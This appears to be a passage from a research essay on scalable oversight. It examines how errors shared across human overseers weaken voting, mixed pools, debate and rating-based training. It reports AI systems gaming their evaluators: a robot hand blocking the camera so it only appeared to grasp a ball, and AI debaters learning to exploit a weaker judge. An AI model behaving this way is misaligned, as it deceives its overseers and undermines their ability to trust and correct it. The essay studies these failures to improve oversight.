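Engineers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to make software reliable by writing it several times. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system follows the majority. Two versions that each fail once in a thousand uses can be expected to fail together more often than once in a million, which would be the rate if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Rushby (2011) explain why in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel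 Systems*. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on a random input, that input is probably a hard one, and the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, put this into mathematics. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs a population of programmers might write that fail on input x. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call θ the difficulty function. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail on a random input is

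(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Since a variance can't be negative, two programs from the same population fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard. This is true even if the programmers never communicate.

The same reasoning applies to people answering questions. Suppose people err 5 percent of the time on nine questions in ten, and 90 percent of the time on the remaining one. One person errs on 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90% = 13.5 percent of questions. If two people erred independently, they would both be wrong on 1.8 percent of questions, but here they are both wrong on 8.3 percent. The correlation between their errors is 0.56, so even an unlimited crowd has an effective number of only 1.8 independent people.

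A majority vote of three people errs on 10.4 percent of all questions, a vote of five on 10.0 percent, and a very large vote on 10 percent, so nearly all of the gain comes from the first few people. On the tenth question, the error rate climbs from 90 percent for one person to 97 percent for three and almost 100 percent for a crowd. Seven people do slightly better overall than any other number, at 9.99 percent. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar case, in which seven versions of a program failed less often than any larger number. Their limit for a very large vote is the share of inputs on which more than half of programs fail, plus half the share on which exactly half do. This is Dietrich and Spiekermann's limit, expressed as a failure rate.

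Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported an experiment on how often separately written programs fail together. Students at two American universities, each working alone, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

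Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to the software engineering blog Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

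Some of the shared mistakes were misunderstandings of geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Each of the common faults Knight and Leveson examined early on appeared in programs from both universities, and the student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of them. A later analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent such faults. By analogy, a pool of overseers who differ only superficially may gain little from its variety.

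*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

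Voting still helped in both experiments. Littlewood and colleagues note that, in Knight and Leveson's data, majority votes of three programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. For the AI programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a vote of three. About 68 percent of the groups of three never failed, but the others failed an average of 416 times, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. Voting removed the effect of rare, very unreliable programs, such as one that failed 10,469 times, but it couldn't correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

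A majority vote across all 48 AI programs would have been right every time, because only 21 of them failed on any test. The same is true of the 27 student programs, since no more than eight ever failed together. Although these errors were correlated, they weren't shared in this report's sense, because most of the pool didn't make them. This is the best evidence in this literature for a mixed pool, but it comes from a favourable setting, with a precise specification and an entrance test that excluded programs with frequent faults. Nobody can give a similar entrance test for most moral or political questions. Littlewood and Rushby also caution that there is very little evidence about how much diversity improves reliability, even on average.

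### Three ways to put a mixed pool into HCH

A mixed pool could replace the copies of a single person in HCH in at least three ways. With node votes, several people answer the question at every node, and the majority answer goes up the tree. In a mixed tree, one person answers at each node, but different nodes have different people. With parallel trees, each member of the pool gets a complete tree of their own copies, and the people at the top of the trees vote on the final answer.

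Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question at each node of a tree with one node at the top, ten below it and a hundred below those, 111 in all. Each person errs on 2 percent of questions, independently of everyone else, and any uncorrected error makes the final answer wrong. With one person per node and no checking, the final answer is right with probability 0.98¹¹¹, or about 11 percent. If five people vote at each node, at least three must err for the majority to be wrong. That happens at about one node in 13,000, so the final answer is right about 99 percent of the time.

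If there is also a shared error, so that everyone gives the same wrong answer on 1 percent of questions, the chance that a tree contains no such question is 0.99¹¹¹, or about 33 percent, and no choice of people can raise the success rate above that.

| Arrangement | Answers needed | Success with personal errors only | Success with shared errors too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tree, no checking | 111 | 11% | 3% |
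| Mixed tree, nine in ten errors caught from above | 111, plus checking | 79% | 26% |
| Node votes with five people | 555 | 99% | 32% |
| Five parallel trees, vote at the top | 555 | 1% | under 1% |
| Pool with no personal errors | – | 100% | 33% |

Spreading different people through the tree achieves nothing by itself and can do harm. If all 111 questions drew on the same ability, a randomly chosen template would either have it or lack it, and a tree of copies would succeed 98 percent of the time. A mixed tree would need all 111 people to have it. Mixing people helps because each person receives someone else's answer and may notice a mistake that the other person would make every time. If people correct nine in ten of the errors that reach them from below, the mixed tree's success rate rises to 79 percent. They would not catch an error they share, because it would look right to them too.

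Parallel trees do badly in this example because each tree is right only 11 percent of the time, and voting makes things worse when the voters are usually wrong. At a 2 percent error rate, a single-person tree is right more than half the time only if it has 34 nodes or fewer. Parallel trees do better when the final question has many possible answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann cite a result by List and Goodin (2001) that the most popular answer in a large group converges on the truth if each voter is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one. If the wrong trees scatter over a hundred different answers, enough parallel trees could still find the right one, even if each is right only 11 percent of the time.

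Node votes seem best in theory, but they work better for short answers than for plans, because different people agree less easily than copies of one person on how to split a question. Parallel trees avoid this problem because each person follows their own plan from top to bottom. They also show when the final answer depends on who is asked, which a tree of copies cannot do. A mixed tree takes the least work of the three, but one extreme member near the top can distort everything that passes through them. When members disagree about values, they may need to bargain instead of vote.

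The assumption that any error spoils the result is strict. A good tree would reach important conclusions by more than one route, and some mistakes would make no difference. The 33 percent figure also depends on errors at different nodes being independent. If shared errors are concentrated in a few subjects, many trees will contain none and others will contain dozens. But under the assumptions of the example, even a 90 percent chance of success requires a shared error rate below one in a thousand. If people vote at every node, personal errors can be twenty times as common and still do little damage.

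### Getting stuck in different places

Voting uses diversity to cancel errors. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Lu Hong and Scott Page, 2004) makes a different argument for diversity, which fits a mixed tree better because people there build on each other's work.

In one simulation, 2,000 points lay around a circle, each with a random value, and solvers searched for a high value. Each solver had its own list of three step sizes. It tried each step in turn, moved whenever this led to a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps helped. In a team, the next solver continued from where the last one had stopped, until none of them could find a higher value. Teams of randomly chosen solvers found better points on average than teams of the solvers who had scored highest alone. The high scorers tended to use similar steps, so they got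 stuck at the same points.

Hong and Page also proved that a large enough random team will outperform an equally large team of the best individuals from a big enough pool. The theorem assumes that no solver finds the best point from every start, that one solver is better on average than all the others, and that wherever one solver is stuck short of the best point, someone in the population can make progress.

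The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is nearly empty, because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. The pool can contain many copies of the same solver, so the team of the best individuals consists entirely of copies of the single best solver and gets stuck exactly where that solver does. The random team eventually includes everyone it needs to reach the best point, because the assumptions guarantee that such people exist. The theorem therefore has little bearing on whether a mixed group would beat a panel of experts who differ from one another.

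This is a strong objection to using the theorem as an argument about hiring or democracy. It is a weaker objection to applying the theorem to HCH, where the alternative to a mixed pool is many copies of one person. A more serious problem for HCH is the theorem's assumption that someone can always make progress. Nearly everyone gets stuck on a shared error, so this assumption excludes the errors that a mixed pool would find hardest to correct. The theorem also assumes that all solvers agree on which of two answers is better. People who disagree about this may undo each other's progress.

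### Choosing the judges

The members of a mixed pool can be selected rather than picked at random. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, considered how to choose people for debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judges. They worried that an untrained person picked at random might fall for false arguments, and that AI systems would then learn to use them. They proposed experiments to test whether researchers can identify good judges, whether good judgment in one subject carries over to others, and whether training improves it.

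Most members of a well-chosen pool may avoid an error that most people make. If selection or training raises each judge's chance of being right on some type of question from 0.4 to 0.6, then by Condorcet's arithmetic the chance that a majority of 101 independent judges is right rises from 2 percent to 98 percent.

Good judges are hard to identify without already knowing the answers. Irving and Askell suggested comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time to think, or of experts. Comparison with other judges should work well for personal errors, since someone who often disagrees with everyone else is usually mistaken. But when most judges share an error, this test rejects the few who are right. Comparison with experts or with people who had more time is a better test for shared errors, but only for those that expertise or time tends to correct.

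Judges who passed the same test or took the same training may also resemble each other more than a random group would, and a higher ρ can cancel part of the gain in accuracy. Selection is open to a political objection too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher David Estlund's view that some people do judge better than others, but that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. People left out of the pool could therefore reasonably object to being ruled by its conclusions.

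## The case that no human committee is enough

Even a panel of the best judges would consist entirely of people alive today. If nearly everyone alive is wrong about something, the panel will probably be wrong too, and nobody on it will notice. Some philosophers and alignment researchers think such errors are common and serious, and that adding more overseers won't help unless the overseers change.

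### Moral catastrophes nobody notices

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably committing some terrible wrong without knowing it. He calls a wrong a moral catastrophe if it is serious, large in scale, and involves many members of society, including those who merely fail to oppose it.

Williams's first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society discriminated by race, sex, religion or birth, fought unnecessary wars, and routinely tortured people. Many of those responsible were sincere. The Romans thought themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, while they went on owning slaves and crucifying people. They recognized their moral progress without seeing how much more they had to make, and Williams thinks we are in the same position. He concedes that some generation might be the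 first to get everything right, but he thinks ours is unlikely to be it. That generation's parents would most likely have got nearly everything right, and his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

The second argument is that a society can go wrong in many ways. It could be mistaken about who has moral standing, how harshly to punish, or what it owes the poor or future generations, and it can usually err in either direction. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States tolerates the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as people, and the wrongness of killing depends on consciousness, slaughtering a hundred million of them a year is as bad as a million murders. And if neither fetuses nor animals matter, about a million women a year may be changing their lives to raise children from accidental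 pregnancies because their culture wrongly taught them that they should.

Suppose someone is 95 percent confident on each of 15 independent questions of this kind that current practice is not catastrophic. The chance that all 15 judgments are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent. Williams thinks this is too generous, partly because many of the possible mistakes exclude each other. If no two of the 15 could occur together, the chance of having avoided them all would be 25 percent. If instead all 15 answers rested on one assumption and were right or wrong together, the chance would be 95 percent. The true figure depends on how far the possible mistakes have common causes.

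Williams assumes that there are moral facts, and accepts that denying this would defeat all of his scenarios. A commenter on a blog post that has the same title as his paper, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, similarly objected that although people in a hundred years may condemn our society, their point of view is not the one true standard either.

Even for someone who believes in moral facts, the argument supports a weaker conclusion about human committees than it first seems to. Humans eventually recognized every past wrong that Williams mentions, so these were errors of a culture or an era, which people of another place or time could correct. There can be no historical example of an error that no human has ever escaped, because nobody would have recorded it as an error. The second argument has a similar limit, because people alive today already argue on both sides of abortion,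 meat and prisons. A mixed pool would therefore include some who are right, even if they were outvoted.

Williams offers one candidate for a real blind spot. The bundle of nerves that connects the two halves of the brain may let a dominant mind in one half give orders to a subordinate mind in the other, rather than unite the halves into a single mind. If so, America contains 300 million slaves whom nobody has tried to help. Yet even here he could cite earlier discussions by the philosopher Thomas Nagel and the brain researcher Joseph Bogen.

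If era-wide errors varied at random from century to century, a committee drawn from many centuries would average them out. On Williams's account, however, moral views have improved over time, so people from the past would mostly bring back old errors. The most useful members would come from the future, and nobody can consult them. Williams therefore wants society to reach their insights sooner, through more research, especially in ethics, and better ways to spread good ideas. He also recommends savings and flexible laws, so that society can change course quickly once it discovers its errors. These measures all rely on ordinary humans with more time and better information, so they could correct an error shared by an era but perhaps not one shared by the whole species.

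### What one mistake could cost

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, apply Williams's idea to the future. Their essay is part of *Better Futures*, a series from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI. They use gambles to measure the value of a future, so one future is twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and extinction is exactly as good as the second for certain. They call a future a "eutopia" if it has at least 90 percent of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve.

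Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace and freedom, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Many people would consider this close to ideal. According to *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a shorter post on the same subject, a guarantee of this future seems intuitively much better than a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best possible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such intuitions are probably mistaken, because a future like this could still lose most of its possible value through one flaw.

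Digital minds, for example, might come to outnumber humans. If people own them as they now own software, that could be a grave injustice on an enormous scale. If digital minds receive full voting rights, they could soon control society, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. People could also adopt the wrong theory of wellbeing. They might fill the universe with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. If those things matter in themselves, that future would lack nearly everything of value. If only conscious experience matters, a future of rich and varied human lives could be the wasteful one. The inhabitants might be content in either case, so they would not protest and reveal the mistake.

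The essay models the value of a future as a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. If five factors are between 0.87 and 0.99 and a sixth is 0.03, their average is 0.78 but their product is only 0.02. With five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the expected value is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores 0.48 or more.

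This result depends mostly on multiplying the factors. If the value of a future were the average of its five factors, a complete failure on one of them would remove at most a fifth of the total. The model also treats the factors as random, as if nobody were trying to get them right. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, acknowledges that a narrow target is not always hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. But engineers could see whether their machines flew, while people who share a moral error may aim carefully at the wrong target and have no comparable way to find out.

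### Intuitions on unfamiliar ground

Wei Dai, the critic of Christiano's proposals, has a more specific reason to expect such errors. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them, and Dai suspects that human values have the same weaknesses. People's moral reactions developed in a narrow range of situations, and he thinks they may make sense only in situations close to those and be almost random elsewhere.

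His example is a computer game in which a species of apparently sentient creatures has evolved by accident. He asks whether the player may shut the game down, and whether it matters if the player first saves the creatures' state but never plans to resume the game. He also asks whether it matters if the player can't save them but could recreate them exactly from a random seed, or if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game or in a second copy on the same computer. The player may have a duty to give the creatures happier lives than they would have had naturally. Leaving the game running could also be wrong, because if the creatures don't matter, it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

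One commenter trusted instinct more than reflection. Followers of a grand theory of society may come to believe they should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, and a gut feeling that this is wrong may be all that stops them. Dai agreed that reflection goes wrong quite often, but he would not trust his gut on the questions about the game. He later suggested using instinct and reasoning to check each other, which is a sensible compromise, though he pointed out elsewhere that both can fail together. People often reason their way to what they already want to believe, and they are sometimes so confident in either their instinct or their reasoning that it overrides the other. He gave Nazism and cults as possible examples of people exploiting these weaknesses in others, and he expected a powerful AI to exploit them better.

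Another commenter thought the comparison with machine learning too pessimistic, because people can notice that a situation is strange and slow down. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very different from those of our ancestors. Dai replied that reasoning may reach the right answer, but perhaps only after a long time and only for the small fraction of people who are especially good at it.

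If intuitions really were random outside familiar cases, a mixed pool of people would disagree about the creatures in the game, which would at least give them a reason not to trust their first reactions. Forethought supports this by observing that intuitions about wellbeing are fairly uniform in practical cases, because similar pressures shaped them, but can be extended to strange cases in many ways, just as many curves can pass through the same few points. Dai's problem is worst for a committee when most people extend their intuitions in the same wrong direction. For example, nearly everyone might feel less concern for a creature without a face or a voice, and a panel from twenty cultures would then neglect the creatures in the game as readily as one person would.

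### How a machine learns its raters' mistakes

Developers often train AI systems by having people rate their answers and rewarding high ratings. Yudkowsky argues that this passes on human mistakes, because raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns to predict ratings perfectly will predict the mistaken ones too, and one that maximizes ratings will favour answers that people overrate.

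In one experiment, people judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped a ball. Training produced a robot that placed its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A bigger or more varied panel would probably have made the same mistake because everyone was watching from the same angle, so adding a second camera would have been more useful than adding another rater.

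Optimization can also turn a rare mistake into a constant one. Suppose a system can choose among 1,000 answers. Raters score 990 of them accurately, none higher than 8 out of 10. The other ten deserve a 2, but they contain a trick that makes every rater give them a 9. Raters are wrong about only 1 percent of the answers, yet a system that picks the highest-rated one will choose a bad answer every time. If only one rater in five falls for the trick, the average rating of a bad answer drops to 3.4 and the system avoids it. A mixed pool of raters therefore helps a great deal with errors that only some of them make, but not with a trick that works on everyone.

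Experiments with wrong labels seem to count against Yudkowsky. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to recognize images using correct labels mixed with many random ones. On handwritten digits, a network was still right 91 percent of the time with 100 random labels for every correct one. On a harder set of images, showing ten kinds of object, accuracy was above 85 percent with ten random labels for every correct one. Networks needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90 percent accuracy on the digits, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

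This works because the right answer is still the most common single label, even though only a small minority of labels are right. A random label for a picture of a 3 will be right a tenth of the time. If one correct label is mixed with 100 random ones, about 11 of the 101 will be 3s, and each of the other nine digits will appear about 10 times. With enough examples, the network can detect this slight lead while the wrong labels largely cancel out.

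Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, established the limit mathematically. Suppose there are K possible labels, each label is wrong with probability p, and all wrong labels are equally likely. The right label then appears with probability 1 − p and each wrong one with probability p/(K − 1), so the right label is the most common as long as

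p < (K − 1)/K

Below this threshold, suitable networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows. With ten possible labels, almost 90 percent of the labels in the data can be wrong. With two, the limit is one half, which is also where Condorcet's majority starts to go wrong.

Rolnick and colleagues also tried concentrating the wrong labels on particular digits. The network still learned well, even when those digits were easy to confuse with the right one, as long as the right label remained at least slightly more common than any wrong one. Training on many people's labels resembles a vote in which the most popular answer wins. If 30 percent of raters give the right answer and the rest split evenly among seven wrong ones, the network can learn the right answer. If 40 percent instead agree on the same wrong answer, the network will tend to learn that answer. Rolnick and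 colleagues also assumed that the noise didn't depend on the particular image and that no adversary had chosen it, whereas human raters may be reliable on most questions and consistently wrong on a few.

A stronger version of the objection is that a capable system might work out the correct rule from the questions people answer well and apply it to those they answer badly. OpenAI researchers tested something similar by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. One reader estimated from the published charts that, on language tasks, the weak model was right about 60 percent of the time, and the strong model agreed with about 90 percent of its right answers and 70 percent of its wrong ones. If each question had two possible answers, the strong model would have been right about 66 percent of the time, so a strong model can avoid some of its supervisor's errors. Another reader noted that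 the strong model would have made some of the shared mistakes even without the weak model's labels, since hard questions tend to be hard for both models. The researchers had correct answers to measure against, but nobody has them for an error that all humans share.

### Changing the deliberators

If the errors come from what people have in common, one remedy is to change the people, or at least their circumstances. Dai suggests putting an AI under the ultimate control of idealized humans, such as simulated people who live together in a safe and familiar environment. Outsiders could not manipulate them, and they would face unfamiliar situations only when they felt ready. Computing their decisions would be impractical at first, so the AI would start by learning from real humans, but it could stop relying on those humans if they became corrupted.

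Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition goes further by changing the deliberators themselves. Each clause of his definition targets a different source of error.

The clause *knew more* is meant to correct factual errors. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was there. The missing fact comes from outside Fred's head, so the clause can correct even a false belief that every human holds. A committee could do that only by discovering the fact for itself.

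*Thought faster*, which also covers thinking more cleverly, is meant to correct poor reasoning. Someone might plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but prefer a simpler method after another week of thought. This should remove many occasion errors, along with shared errors that come from limited time or memory, but not a bias that would still seem just as reasonable after a thousand years of thought.

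The clause *were more the people we wished we were* is meant to correct motives that people reject in themselves. For example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he wants to protect others, but he actually hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. The clause could remove a prejudice that everyone has, as long as people would rather not have it.

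The phrase *had grown up farther together* adds the effects of living with other people, because Yudkowsky doesn't want to know what each person would become alone in a padded cell. Contact with others could correct personal and cultural errors. Enough simulated growth might also correct errors shared by a whole era, since the AI would in effect simulate future people, whom no committee can consult. Yudkowsky wants to learn now which ordinary practices would horrify our future selves, and he mentions keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school as possible examples.

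Two further clauses limit the AI to matters on which the extrapolation *converges* and people's wishes *cohere*. If the AI can't predict what people would come to want, it should leave their options open. A strong, settled wish of 10 percent of humanity may outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 percent, so coherence is not a simple majority vote. These clauses reduce the risk that the AI acts on one person's or one culture's error, but an error that everyone still shares after extrapolation would easily meet both conditions. The last two clauses, *extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* and *interpreted as we wish that interpreted*, let people's extrapolated wishes revise the procedure in case the programmers designed it badly.

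Extrapolation still starts from the people we have now. Yudkowsky accepts this, and compares it to climbing a mountain from "the foothills of your current self". The AI needs a definition of wisdom before it can make Fred wiser, so it can't begin by asking how a wiser Fred would define it. It can ask how Fred would define wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, then extrapolate in that direction and ask again. This could take Fred a long way, but an early mistake about what counts as an improvement could send every later step in the wrong direction.

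Some critics doubt that extrapolation can improve people who are rotten. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who calls humanity rotten must be comparing it with something better, and that this idea of something better came from a human mind. This is a good answer for faults that people can recognize, but it is less convincing if the error affects the standard they use to recognize faults. If everyone cares too little about strangers and, on reflection, wishes to be even more devoted to family and friends, making them more like the people they wish they were would make the error worse.

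Yudkowsky also worries that only 20 percent of people may be nice, or would become nice when extrapolated. The other 80 percent might then allow anyone with a computer to create sentient beings and torture them. He calls this "a real possibility". But he refuses to rule it out by writing a list of rights into the system, because he would expect to get at least three out of ten wrong. One safeguard he considers is a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or stop it.

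But that judge would be a present-day human. Yudkowsky himself points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If one of them had been the Last Judge and seen the America of 2000, he might well have pressed the off switch.

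## The case for designing around shared errors

A procedure might make good use of people's judgment even if nobody can rid them of their shared errors. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats systematic human error, including moral blind spots, as a problem of mechanism design. The designer accepts that the judges are flawed and decides what to ask them, what to show them and how to combine their answers, so that AI systems trained on those answers still turn out well. The agenda assumes that an AI system's output has a true quality that someone could in principle learn, even if no judge can see it at the time.

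### An argument that survives wrong answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, applied this idea to AI debate before a human judge. Theorists usually treat a debate as a shortcut through a much larger computation, such as a tree in which humans answer the questions at the lowest nodes. The tree is too large to run in full, so the debaters pick out the important branches, and the result is only as trustworthy as the tree. If people are systematically wrong about something, the tree has to reach its conclusion through other questions that avoid the mistake, which Irving thought was a demanding requirement.

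He proposed a weaker assumption. Treat the human as an oracle H that takes a question and returns an answer, and let μ be a probability distribution over questions. Then assume that

H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ

and that nobody knows which questions these are. The debate has two unequal players. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her:

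1. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions for rejection. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
2. Alice and Bob debate, and the debate puts some questions to the human.
3. Whenever one of these questions is marked, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every rewriting Bob could make. This protects against human error even if Bob doesn't know where the errors are. One of the possible rewritings corrects exactly the answers that humans get wrong. A winning argument survives this rewriting too, so its conclusion would still follow if the humans had made no mistakes.

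Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 percent, so Bob can rewrite 100 answers. If Alice's argument is a chain of 50 answers that must all be right, Bob can make it fail by changing one. If she needs a majority of 1,000 answers and has 700, Bob can change 100 of those and she still wins. With 550 she would lose, even if every human answer was correct. This protection therefore also prevents Alice from establishing true claims that have only thin support.

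Christiano's security amplification tries to keep misleading questions away from people, whereas this protocol allows for people answering them wrongly. The protocol works with any oracle, whether one person, a set of copies or the majority of a mixed pool. A mixed pool would make the assumption easier to meet, because removing personal and cultural errors leaves more of the error allowance for shared errors.

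Bob's rule has to cover every possible question, so it is far too large to write down. Irving suggested saving a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would reject a given question, and Cliff returns to his saved state after each reply, so he can't adjust his rule as the debate goes on. Testing him on random questions from μ shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving did not see how to build him up gradually during the debate.

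A later protocol also penalizes fragile arguments. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give an example in which Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If she says 66 papers meet both conditions and the claim is false, she must have misreported at least 17 of them, so Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she says only 50 do, a single misreported paper could make the claim false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol instead lets him win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

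This saves a lot of work when papers rest on further claims. If each claim rests on 99 others, there are 970,299 claims three levels down, but Bob has at least one chance in 64 of following a falsehood all the way there. Li and colleagues assume the human judges those final claims correctly, so their protocol can catch Alice's false claims, but not one that the judge also believes.

### Which questions the errors are counted on

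An error rate means little unless we know which questions it covers. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally encounter from those that trained debaters steer towards, which can be very different.

Suppose people normally meet a million questions, all equally often, and get 5,000 of them wrong. Their error rate is 0.5 percent, below an ε of 1 percent. A debate that asked 200 of these questions at random would get about one wrong answer. But debaters choose questions to win. If they learn to take half of their questions from those 5,000, about 100 of the 200 answers will be wrong, even though people's error rate on the questions they normally meet is still 0.5 percent.

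Some evidence suggests that debaters learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained AI debaters before a weaker AI judge and found that they were likely to exploit it unless the rules restricted them. Limiting the length of their arguments prevented this, but also left critics less room to explain subtle mistakes. A human judge may have different weaknesses, but debaters would have the same incentive to find them.

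Neither choice of μ works well in the example. If μ covers the questions people normally meet, the assumption is true, but Bob can mark 10,000 questions, enough to cover all 5,000 bad ones and 5,000 others, so he could rewrite at least half of the answers in the debate. If μ covers the questions asked in the debate, Bob can rewrite only about two of the 200 answers, but the assumption is false because half of those answers are wrong.

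In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε by experiment, since many of the questions we would want to ask humans have no known right answers. Irving gave two options. Sometimes a team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, and developers could roughly estimate ε by comparing ordinary answers with the team's. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system can no longer make progress on the work they need, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing".

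The first option finds only errors that expertise and time correct. If the team shares a mistake with everyone else, the two sets of answers agree and the estimate of ε comes out too low. The second option shows how much error the developers can allow for, which may be less than people make. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes another design whose guarantees depend on how often a human carries out a check incorrectly, and it also leaves whoever applies the method to supply that number.

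Dai's other objection used an oracle that is never wrong. Suppose it can tell whether any computer program eventually stops, and Alice claims that a particular program stops but can't prove it. Only a tiny fraction of all questions about programs are relevant to this one. If Bob knows which program the debate is about when he chooses his rule, he can mark all the relevant questions, and Alice loses even though every answer was correct.

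Irving's reply addressed only the first objection, and in his protocol Bob sees the question before anyone takes the snapshot. This is a serious problem for the errors that matter most here, such as errors about whether digital minds can suffer. Questions on that subject are a tiny part of what people normally discuss, so Bob could rewrite every human judgment about it. A separate limit for each subject would restrain him, but people may be wrong about digital minds far more than 1 percent of the time. The protocol is most useful when the evidence for a claim is spread over many ordinary questions. UK AISI still lists the design of a debate that blocks questions exploiting systematic human bias as an open problem.

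### Evaluators who already know the machine's answer

How often people err also depends on what they see before they judge. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people who check answers from an AI system they know is usually right.

In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. A reanalysis found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one, and those who sent none did best. Harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise trusting the model. Someone who knows 30 percent of the answers and accepts the model's for the rest, where it is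 right 70 percent of the time, scores 79 percent without catching any of the model's mistakes by reasoning. This advantage disappears as models become able to answer everything the person can. In a second task, about long stories that people had no time to read, the strategy would have been little use, and the pattern did not appear.

In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after talking with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, and people using it were right 69 percent. Others who also saw the model's arguments for both answers reached 73 percent, not significantly different from the model alone.

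The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of questions the model had written to guide their research.

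The guided group was right 73 percent of the time and the other group 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75 percent. Research moved people towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, but on average it still made them more confident in the wrong answers. Many people treated finding no contradiction as support for the answer, and experts judged that only 39 percent of the guiding questions were likely to help a non-expert find the model's mistake.

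If every evaluator sees the model's answer first, confirmation bias can lead them to make the same error instead of different ones, and a mixed pool would then lose much of its advantage. One remedy is to hide the answer until people have judged for themselves, though Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators may still guess it. They also stress that their results apply to simple procedures and provide little evidence about longer debates.

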